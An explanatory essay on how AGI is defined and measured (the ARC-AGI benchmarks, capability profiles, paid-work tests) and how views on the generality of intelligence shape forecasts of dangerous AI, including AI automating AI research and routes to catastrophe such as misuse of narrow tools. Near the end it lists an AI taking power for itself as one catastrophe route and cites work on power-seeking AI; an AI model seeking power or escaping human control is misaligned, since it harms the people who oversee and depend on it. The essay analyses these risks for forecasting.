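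Chollet's paper introduced a benchmark now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by filling in each closed shape. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. The puzzles require no language or school knowledge, only basic ideas about objects and shapes that people acquire very early.

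The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved 20% of the tasks by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the best scores were still around 34% in early 2024, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold in the meantime. This fits Chollet's view well, since the extra data had made the models much more skilled at other tasks.

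Scores rose once systems began adapting to each puzzle while solving it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the benchmarks, describes two ways of doing this. Some contestants briefly trained their model on each puzzle's own examples, an approach that scored 53.5% in the 2024 contest. OpenAI's o1 and o3 instead reasoned at length before answering.

The foundation released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. People spend about five minutes on each puzzle, up from 30 seconds for the originals. ARC Prize (2025) contrasted the puzzles with benchmarks that test "PhD++" skills, and reported that reasoning systems scored below 10% at launch. The winner of that year's contest reached 24%. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, four teams passed 85% in December 2026, and the best reached 91.25%.

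These scores are weaker evidence of general learning than they appear, because developers can train models for ARC puzzles too, and the test may then measure skill instead of the ability to learn. Developers can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train it on millions of the results. The foundation suspects that something like this has happened with leading models, by accident or design. While solving a puzzle that showed colours only as numbers, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. This shows that the model had learned from ARC material, but it doesn't prove that Google deliberately trained it for the test, because much of that material is public.

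### A game without instructions

For the third version, ARC-AGI-3, the foundation replaced the puzzles with 135 simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains the controls or the aim. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. In one game, players have to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols.

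To check that two games were different enough, the designers looked for a single program that could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They left out letters, numbers and familiar pictures such as keys, but kept objects, gravity and characters that pursue goals. Dubey and colleagues found that people play badly without such clues, so the games give an advantage to any player that already shares human expectations about how the world works.

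The score for a level is

$$\text{score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $h$ is the number of actions in the human baseline and $a$ is the number the AI took, with a small, capped bonus for beating the baseline. If people need 10 actions and the AI needs 100, it scores $(10/100)^2 = 1\%$. In official tests it would actually score zero, because the foundation saves money by stopping a system after five times the human number of actions. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes a fifteenth of the score and the last a third.

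The result is easy to misread because the scoring squares the ratio of baseline actions to actions taken. A system or person that finished every game but always took twice as many actions as the baseline would score 25%.

The baseline was originally the second-best human player on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this rewarded luck, because in at least one level players had to make an early choice blindly, and it could rule out a short solution. A player could also beat the baseline easily on most levels and still score below 100% because of one poor level. ARC Prize later switched to the median player and raised the maximum for a level from 100% to 115%, but scores rose by only about half a percentage point.

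A larger problem is the claim that people can solve 100% of the games, which means only that at least two people, out of roughly ten who tried, finished each one. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official scores, people finished in only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The foundation also tested 414 candidate games to arrive at its 135, and revised or dropped any that people found too hard, so the 100% figure reflects how the games were selected and isn't a finding about people. On the other hand, the median covers only those who completed a level, so it is a higher standard than a typical person's performance.

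### From below 1% to almost 100%

In March 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and leading models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. The foundation argued that AI reasoning works only in fields where a model already has plenty of knowledge and a way to check its answers, while human reasoning has no such limit. The claim about people goes too far, since neurologists do poorly with heart cases and many children who calculate easily in a market struggle with written division.

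The claim about AI soon came into doubt as well, partly because a model's score could depend on the harness, the software that shows it the game and passes on its moves. With a harness written by researchers at Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from zero to 97.1% on a version of one game but still scored zero on another. The foundation reasonably concluded that such a harness mostly contains its designers' own knowledge of particular games.

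In July, OpenAI objected that the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness made its models forget. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. Neither feature adds any knowledge about the games. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, Sol completed all six levels.

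The foundation now reports both kinds of result. Under its standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other set-up uses the developer's own memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for a model tested in September, at different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
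| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did very well at every setting when its memory was left intact. People also remember what they were thinking a minute ago when they play a game, so testing Astra this way seems the fairer comparison with people. The standard set-up is better for comparing models from different companies.

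In the maximum-effort run with memory, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, the foundation had expected that AI would still need many more actions than people even when it could finish the games. The foundation also observed Astra creating a compact shorthand for each game's objects and rules. In a separate test where it could write programs, Astra wrote a route-finder for the maze game, added rules for combat and patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

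This is strong evidence that a machine can now learn an unfamiliar game from very little play. It is harder to judge whether it learns as efficiently as a person in Chollet's sense. The number of actions measures only the experience gained during the test, while everything OpenAI did beforehand counts as prior knowledge, and outsiders don't know how much of it resembled these games. People also arrive with a lifetime of experience. Astra's best run cost about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

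Faisal reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with memory features by December. The winner of a separate contest for systems made specially for these games scored 72.56%.

The foundation doesn't consider Astra to be AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. The foundation is now thinking about how to test whether AI can improve itself and produce open-ended innovations. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes the planned ARC-AGI-4 as a test of such innovation, and TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) mentions yearly releases up to a fifth version.

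A score of 0.5% at launch shows that AI has a weakness, but not that it is far behind people overall. The foundation looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, so a new version can begin near zero as long as any such tasks exist. The time it takes AI to do well on each version may be more informative. It was about five years for ARC-AGI-1 and about six months for ARC-AGI-3.

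### Profiles, levels and paid work

Other researchers test AI for abilities that people already have. Dan Hendrycks and more than 30 colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), define AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They based their test on the theory of mental abilities that grew partly out of Carroll's work. The test has ten parts, each worth 10%, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, vision, speed and several kinds of memory. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored a little under 60%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

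The scores on the individual parts are more useful than the total. A system with full marks on nine parts and zero on long-term memory would score 90%, yet it couldn't retain what it learned about its job from one day to the next. The choice of parts is also open to question because, like g, they come from studies of how people differ. A machine could match people on all ten and still lack an ability that all healthy people share.

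Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate AI systems' performance and breadth separately. An "emerging" system performs roughly as well as an unskilled person, a "competent" one at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one in the top 10%, a "virtuoso" one in the top 1%, and a "superhuman" one better than everybody. Each level can apply to a narrow field or to a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. The team originally rated the protein-folding program AlphaFold as superhuman in a narrow field and ChatGPT as emerging across a wide range of tasks.

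A general system only has to reach its level on most tasks, so two systems at the same level could have different weaknesses. Goldfeder and colleagues repeat their objection about finite resources here, but Morris and colleagues require only human levels of performance on a wide range of tasks, and educated adults reach the lower of those levels with finite brains.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson had similarly suggested that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs people get paid for. In OpenAI's benchmark GDPval, introduced in 2025, professionals from 44 occupations compare AI work with human work on tasks such as writing a legal brief. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no GDPval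 result for Astra, so the model's game results don't show whether it meets OpenAI's definition.

ARC Prize calls automating most economically valuable work a useful goal but the wrong measure of intelligence, because developers can train systems for one job at a time. How a system learned accounting may matter to an employer, even if it hardly matters to the accountant who loses her job. Tax law changes, and a system that needed expensive retraining every year to keep up would be a worse replacement than the employer would expect from its test score.

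### Speed of adaptation as a target

Goldfeder and colleagues, who think people are specialised, would give up AGI as a goal and aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". Such a system could learn to outperform people at anything they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills rather than by a checklist of skills, which they argue would never be complete because people can always think of another one to add.

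They admit that this is close to Chollet's definition. The main difference is that Chollet wants to compare machines with people, whereas they think human performance is at most a useful guide early on. A machine that learned to control a fusion reactor might do something very valuable that no person could attempt, and a benchmark limited to human tasks would miss it.

Their proposal is harder to carry out than they suggest. A tester can't try every useful task, so she still has to choose a sample, and they don't define "useful". If one system learns medicine quickly and another learns logistics quickly, which is more adaptable depends on the tasks she chose. She also has to decide how to measure speed. Counted in actions, Astra learned the ARC games about twice as fast as the median person, but it cost over 25 times as much per game. Someone with a large budget and little time would call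 Astra the better learner, but someone with a small budget and plenty of time might not.

### What a forecaster of danger can use

The same high score supports different conclusions depending on how human abilities work, if machine abilities fit together in a similar way.

| Benchmark | What a high score suggests if people rely on one general ability | What it suggests if people rely on many specialised ones |
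|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | The system could soon learn most things people can | It has matched people at puzzles that suit human instincts about objects and goals |
| Hendrycks's profile | It has the parts from which people build their other skills | It has matched ten human abilities and may lack others |
| DeepMind's general levels | It will probably do about as well on tasks outside the test | It can do the tasks in the test, so the sample must be very wide |
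| Paid work | It could move into new occupations with little training | It can do the tested jobs, and each new one may need its own data |
| Speed of adaptation | It could take up almost any useful field quickly | It could take up fields similar to those in the test |

A forecaster who isn't sure which view is right should start with direct tests of dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer networks. A system that can do this is dangerous no matter how it acquired the skill or what else it can do. Most of these benchmarks don't measure such skills. Tests of ordinary paid work come closest in fields such as programming, but they leave out criminal tasks.

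Direct tests have a weakness too, because a system that fails today might succeed after a week of practice. Chollet and Goldfeder and colleagues are right to prefer measuring the ability to learn, though puzzles with coloured grids are very different from most of the fields that matter. A more relevant test would give a system the manual for an invented computer network, with its own programming language, and record how much practice, time and money it needs before it can find the security flaws. The result would apply to real networks even if abilities are specialised, and if they are general, it would also be a warning about other fields.

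The forecaster should also let the system use every tool and memory feature that a determined user would. ARC Prize has good reasons to publish a standard score, but in September that score was 62.7% for Astra, while a different set-up available at the time got 99.9% from the same model.

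## How do beliefs about human generality change forecasts of dangerous AI?

Even a forecaster who has tested today's AI thoroughly has to guess how soon it will gain the skills it lacks. Yudkowsky observed that people who give more credit to general intelligence also tend to expect larger returns from improving it. He thinks this makes sense, because if many fields share the same mental subproblems, getting better at those subproblems helps in all the fields. And if an AI can rewrite its own methods faster than a brain can rewire itself, it already has a kind of general ability, because it can acquire other skills more quickly.

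AI research is one of the fields that would benefit, which is why some people expect an intelligence explosion, or rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI improving AI. Suppose each unit of progress in AI lets the improved system produce $r$ further units. If $r$ is less than 1, the total is

$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

The total is 2 when $r$ is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. When $r$ is above 1, each round is larger than the last, and growth continues until something runs out, such as computer chips. Someone who thinks abilities are mostly separate has a reason to choose a low $r$, because an AI that gets better at writing code may get no better at choosing experiments.

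Yudkowsky accepts that a person can hold one of the two beliefs without the other. An AI might overtake people only because it runs faster and its copies share information more easily. Or an AI with a specialised talent for programming might build itself a new specialised ability for each field, which a human brain can't do. So a person who thinks the mind is a bundle of separate tools could still expect an intelligence explosion.

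### Any skill or all of them?

The dates in this example are invented. Suppose that three skills could make an AI dangerous, and that AI will acquire them in 2027, 2029 and 2034. If any one of them is enough, AI becomes dangerous in 2027, but if it needs all three, the date is 2034. Now suppose that one shared ability drives all three skills, so that they arrive in 2029, 2030 and 2030. Whether AI needs just one skill or all three then changes the date by only a year.

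Forecasters usually give probabilities instead of exact dates. Suppose each skill has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030.

| How the skills are related | Chance of at least one by 2030 | Chance of all three by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Each arrives independently | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Equally likely to be independent or shared | 69% | 31% |
| One ability produces all three | 50% | 50% |

Believing that human intelligence is general doesn't always mean expecting dangerous AI sooner. If any one of three skills is enough to cause a catastrophe, separate abilities are more worrying, because there are three chances for something to go wrong early, but a shared ability is more worrying if a catastrophe requires all three skills.

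The table, however, fixes the chance for each skill at 50%, and someone who expects high returns from improving a shared ability would probably raise it. If each skill has a 70% chance and all three depend entirely on a shared ability, the chance of all three is also 70%. These figures don't show which skills a catastrophe would need.

### A threshold for generality

In his 2023 essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis argued that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't, so generality arrives all at once. He compares it to Turing-completeness, since a system that narrowly misses being Turing-complete can't do some things that every Turing-complete system can. If he is right, nobody can predict when AI will become general by extending a trend in test scores, because the trend describes only systems that aren't yet general.

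Ruthenis was confident that language models hadn't crossed it. If we tell a model that a variable called "vulpnftj" equals −1 and ask for 3 + vulpnftj, it answers 2, although that name was almost certainly not in its training data. He thinks the model has a ready-made procedure for arithmetic with slots for names and values. He explains everything else models do in the same way, with more abstract procedures for subjects such as physics or philosophy. On this account, a model can fill in slots but can't build a new procedure, so making it larger won't make it general.

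He allows for a delay between an AI gaining general intelligence and becoming powerful, since modern humans hunted and gathered for thousands of years before they built civilisations. But he expects developers to miss this stage, because the general part of the system would control little at first and the whole system would look like any other capable AI.

One reader agreed that there might be a threshold but thought the abilities leading up to it would improve gradually. He also pointed out that AI was already helping researchers build better AI, and saw no clear reason why crossing a threshold should start a much more powerful cycle. He suggested testing for generality by training a model on text that never mentions a field such as complexity theory, then seeing whether it could invent the field when shown the problems that led to it.

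Ruthenis had considered a similar test, training an AI on knowledge up to some date and checking whether it could make later discoveries. If the discoveries came soon after that date, the AI might succeed just by combining known ideas, but if they came 80 years later, most people would fail too. He accepted that a fair test should exist between these extremes but didn't know how to find it. This makes his theory hard to use for forecasting, because a forecaster couldn't tell whether the threshold was ten years away or had already been passed.

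### One mind or many tools

The economist Robin Hanson does not expect anything like a threshold. He thinks intelligence consists of many tools and pieces of knowledge, which different groups develop, sell and copy. On this view, improvements would spread through the economy, and no single project would get far ahead. Yudkowsky, who debated him on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008, thought that a few deep insights could produce a system able to improve itself, and that the project that built it might quickly surpass the rest of the world.

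If each field needs its own tools, a forecaster can ask how far each field has come. Hanson did this informally and reported the results in *The Age of Em* (2016). Experienced AI researchers typically told him that their own subfield had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human ability in twenty years. At a constant rate, the whole distance would take between $20/0.10 = 200$ and $20/0.05 = 400$ years. This estimate depends on the assumption that no common method will speed up many subfields at once, which Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

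### Chollet and Yudkowsky in 2017

Chollet rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. Yudkowsky answered him point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.)

Chollet argued that intelligence always depends on its situation, which includes a body, an environment and a culture. A newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence. He concluded that improving the brain alone would achieve little, just as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt doesn't increase its output. He expected civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI over centuries, and thought such an AI would be no more able to build something smarter than itself than a single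 person is.

He also appealed to the no-free-lunch theorem to show that general intelligence doesn't exist. Yudkowsky replied with a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives

$$P(\text{heads next}) = \frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and at 151/227, or about 67%, after 150 heads and 75 tails. Someone who always says 73% will do best if the coin has exactly that bias. Laplace's rule will do nearly as well on the same coin after a couple of hundred tosses, and it can also learn any other bias. If the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule settles on one-third, while a person notices the pattern and predicts every toss. So one learner can be more general than another even though no learner is best in every possible world.

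Yudkowsky accepted that an AI would need some experience of each new situation but saw no reason to think it would need much. His evidence was AlphaGo Zero, a program Google DeepMind announced in 2017. It started with only the rules of Go and surpassed all human players after three days of playing against itself. People had built up knowledge of Go over many centuries, and Yudkowsky asked why an AI couldn't overtake human knowledge of how to reason or do science in the same way.

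AlphaGo Zero surpassed human knowledge of Go in three days partly because Go is unusually easy to practise. It played 4.9 million games in that time, because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and always determine who won. A new drug, by contrast, may need years of trials before anyone knows whether it works. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence against the claim that no single system can surpass what a civilisation has learned, but weak evidence that a system could do so in most sciences.

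Chollet also pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that all human brains have nearly the same size and design, so we can't infer from the differences between people what a mind a hundred times larger could do. By Chollet's reasoning, we could conclude from the smartest chimpanzees' failure to build rockets that no human would ever reach the moon. Yudkowsky's reply to the argument from IQ is strong, but it doesn't establish how much a given increase in intelligence would achieve.

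Chollet and Yudkowsky's most useful disagreement for forecasting was about bottlenecks. Chollet wrote that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI, and that science advances at a steady rate even though it keeps gaining people and tools. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster but their computers stayed the same. He guessed that progress might be only 50 times faster, which would still be an enormous change. He broadly agreed that recent science had advanced steadily, but blamed human bureaucracies for it not speeding up.

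Chollet claimed that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially in practice. Yudkowsky also cited world economic output as a counterexample, since it has grown exponentially. That refutes the general claim, but self-improvement can still be slow, as an economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double.

### Does a general mind need to learn efficiently?

Chollet and Yudkowsky wrote before large language models became widely useful. These models suggested another way to become general, which we can compare with the older idea in two rough formulas:

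- general intelligence = a strong ability to learn + a little experience of each field;
- general intelligence = a modest ability to learn + a great deal of experience of nearly every field.

Some participants in online debates about AI prefer the second formula. They reject the criticism that models aren't general because they do badly on tasks unlike anything in their training. People also do badly on unfamiliar tasks, they argue, as players did in Dubey and colleagues' disguised video games, so this weakness can't rule out general intelligence. On this view, developers would only have to widen the training until few important tasks were unfamiliar. AI should then master fields with plenty of written records or practice problems first, and the rest as companies collect the data.

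A person who joins a new company learns in a few months how it works, although nobody has written most of it down. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that models' inability to learn on the job like this was a major obstacle, and expected it to take until about 2032 to overcome.

A rough calculation shows how this belief can lead to an even later date. By the age of 20, a person may have heard and read 200 million words, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on text equivalent to roughly 10 trillion, or 50,000 times as much. If the amount of text models need to reach the same level halved every year, they would catch up in $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 16$ years, around 2040. If it fell by two-thirds every year, they would take about ten years. This gap has to close before AGI arrives if AGI requires human efficiency, but not under the second formula. The comparison leaves out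 everything people learn by seeing and doing, so the true gap may be smaller.

### What has happened since

Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero was evidence against Hanson's view, because one fairly simple method had replaced a collection of specialised tools and human examples. Hanson wasn't persuaded that success at one board game showed much about how many tools a broadly capable mind needs. When DeepMind used the same method for chess, it trained a separate network for each game, so each trained player, like Deep Blue, could play only one game.

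Language models are much stronger evidence against Hanson's idea of many separate tools. A company can train one network, by one method, to answer questions about law, write programs and translate Japanese. Hanson's estimate of centuries also looks far too long, since several of the subfields he asked about, including language and vision, advanced a great deal within ten years of his book.

He was right, though, to doubt Yudkowsky's expectation that one project with a few insights might suddenly leave everyone behind. Several companies have models of similar ability, and they got there through years of visible progress, with huge amounts of computing power and human writing. This doesn't rule out a sudden jump later, once AI does most of the research.

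The same models contradict Chollet's 2017 description of AI, which said that every intelligent system was highly specialised. They fit his and Henrich's emphasis on culture better.

Of the views discussed here, Ruthenis's is the hardest to reconcile with AI's results in mathematics. In July 2025, general-purpose language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. AI systems have since settled questions that mathematicians had worked on for decades. Ruthenis had expected systems below the threshold to be of no real use for intellectual progress. He could say that these systems have now crossed it, but then he would have to explain why their improvement looked steady rather than sudden. He could also say that the proofs only combine known ideas, but much of human mathematics does that too, so the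 threshold would matter less.

The proofs also show that an AI can surpass experts without learning as efficiently as a person. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof and a model can practise on millions of problems. Success there is weaker evidence about fields such as management, where it may take years to find out whether a decision was good. The rapid rise of scores on ARC-AGI-3, whose games were new to the AI, is harder to reconcile with the view that AI is decades away from learning as efficiently as people. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Patel has at least changed his mind about the date and now expects superintelligence by 2030.

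### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The most discussed recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a research group called the AI Futures Project. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent, meaning much better than the best people at almost everything. In November 2026 the group concluded that AI would probably take over AI research on schedule.

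In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the forecasters expect one in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks. The forecasters give it a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

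METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did the most to change the minds of Lifland and colleagues. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4% under even their most aggressive model.

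The public can't check most of the reasons for METR's estimate, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and say which depended on the removed evidence.

A doubling is larger than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers themselves must be. AI improves because companies use more computing power for training and because they find better methods. If each normally supplies half of the progress and only the methods speed up, they must improve three times as fast for the total to double:

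$$0.5 + 3 \times 0.5 = 2$$

Finding better methods also takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

$$\text{speed of finding methods} \propto \sqrt{\text{researchers' work} \times \text{computing power for experiments}}$$

With the same computing power, researchers would have to do $3^2 = 9$ times as much work. Allowing for other assumptions, she estimates a range of 4 to 9 times, then raises her best guess to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff give a similar figure of about 12.

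These numbers are evidence against Chollet's claim that human brains were never a bottleneck. Her formula also implies that researchers who thought 1,000 times faster would find new methods $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$ times as fast, which is close to Yudkowsky's guess from 2017.

To make a researcher ten times as fast, AI must help with at least 90% of her work. If it did 80% instantly and couldn't help with the rest, she would be only five times as fast, because the remaining fifth would still take as long as before. AI research includes programming, statistics, writing and planning, so a tenfold speed-up would mean either that these tasks require many of the same skills or that developers had trained AI for each of them.

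Lifland and colleagues then predict when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, using several methods:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
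| Extend the growth in research speed-up for each point on an index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The full model gives a later date if its runs must also match an estimate of only 1.2 for May 2026. The other predictions fall within about a year of each other, but they aren't independent. Most rely on data from Anthropic, so they will be wrong together if its recent progress was unusual.

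### Which assumptions are about generality

Most of the steps up to the Superhuman AI Researcher depend on measured speed. AI research is a broad field, but it is only one field, so a forecaster could accept these steps and still think that people and machines have many separate abilities.

Belief in generality matters much more for the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at nearly everything. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's evidence isn't relevant to this step. People who expect it to take a long time usually think AI companies will need new data from other fields, which faster AI research can't supply. Tadepalli finds their view plausible but hasn't settled on it. He also thinks that extra computing power for experiments probably caused some of the acceleration, which would weaken the forecast even for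 AI research.

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts a number on this disagreement. He altered the AI Futures Project's model by dividing research judgement into two skills. One is predicting whether an idea that works in a small experiment will still work in a large one, which researchers can check by running both. The other is knowing whether a better test score means a better product, which is hard to check. The original model lets AI's research judgement improve by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. ronbodkin keeps this rate for the first skill and reduces it to half a standard deviation for the second.

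| Yearly improvement in the skill that is hard to check | Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives |
|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | June 2027 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | February 2029 |

If both skills improve together, as they would if one ability drove them, the milestone comes 20 months earlier in his model. The rate of 0.5 is a guess, and a lower rate would delay the date further. The model also assumes that AI needs every skill, so the weakest skill sets the date, as in the 2034 example.

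Beliefs about generality also affect how people interpret the measured speed-up. Cotra explains that the public evidence for the speed-up comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single number. If one ability underlies most of the scores, a faster rise in the index means faster progress in almost every field, but if abilities are separate, the index might rise quickly because of a few well-funded fields while others hardly improve.

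Two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI. They disagree less about how fast scores will rise than about how well the scores measure progress towards human-level AI.

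AI Futures Project's own forecasts have moved a great deal for reasons that have little to do with generality. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the forecasters expected less help from AI before that point. By April 2026, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario, and later revised this to about 75%. Nine months after the 65% estimate, the group calculated that, if METR's figures were correct, AI's speed-up of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario.

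## Could an AI that surpasses people in only a few fields cause a catastrophe?

The AI Futures Project's last milestone is an AI that beats the best experts at virtually everything, but AI might cause a catastrophe long before then. How many abilities it would need depends on how the catastrophe happens. There are four main possibilities:

- people misuse an AI tool and supply the abilities it lacks;
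- an AI that is good only at AI research builds broader systems;
- many narrow systems together do what one general system could;
- an AI takes power for itself.

The answer also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) uses a lower standard of more than $1 trillion in damage and a higher standard of existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Software can do serious harm without any intelligence. In 2017 a malicious program called NotPetya spread through company networks around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage, a hundredth of Carlsmith's lower standard.

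### Misuse of a narrow tool

Even an extremely narrow AI tool can be dangerous if someone misuses it, because that person chooses the goal, makes the plan and does the physical work. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that a program for finding new medicines could also propose thousands of highly toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons. The program couldn't make the molecules or plan an attack.

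How much a tool like this adds depends on who uses it. Suppose an attack has $n$ stages that must all succeed, each with its own independent chance $p_i$. The chance of the whole attack succeeding is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

and a tool that makes stage $i$ certain multiplies $P$ by $1/p_i$. The figures in this table are invented and assume five stages.

| Attacker | Chance at each of the four easier stages | Chance at the hardest stage | Whole attack without the tool | Whole attack if the tool does the hardest stage |
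|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 20% | 5% | 0.008% | 0.16% |
| Expert | 90% | 5% | 3.3% | 66% |

Both attackers become 20 times as likely to succeed, but the novice still almost always fails. A broad assistant that raised the novice's chance to 50% at every stage would raise the overall chance of success to about 3%. A narrow tool is therefore most dangerous in the hands of people who can already do nearly everything else, while a broad one could also help the far larger number of people who can't.

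In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much broad AI assistants helped novices. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. Half could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other half could use only the internet.

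Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far from statistically significant. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%.

The trial can't rule out a substantial benefit, because so few people in either group finished. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Some results also suggest that AI helped a little. 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, and the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

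Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn laboratory technique better by watching someone than by reading instructions. They also warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. They tested general models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best, and their volunteers were novices. We can therefore learn very little from the trial about what an expert could do with a specialised tool.

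Computer attacks don't require laboratory technique. A program that could only find and exploit security flaws could still attack thousands of targets at once, and its user would need little more than a list of them. But defenders can run the same program and repair the flaws it finds, so the damage would depend heavily on who has it first. To cause $1 trillion of damage, attackers would probably have to disable something that whole countries rely on, such as electricity or payments, and keep it disabled. An existential catastrophe seems more likely to come from a biological attack, because an infectious disease can keep spreading without further help from the attacker.

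### An AI that is good only at AI research

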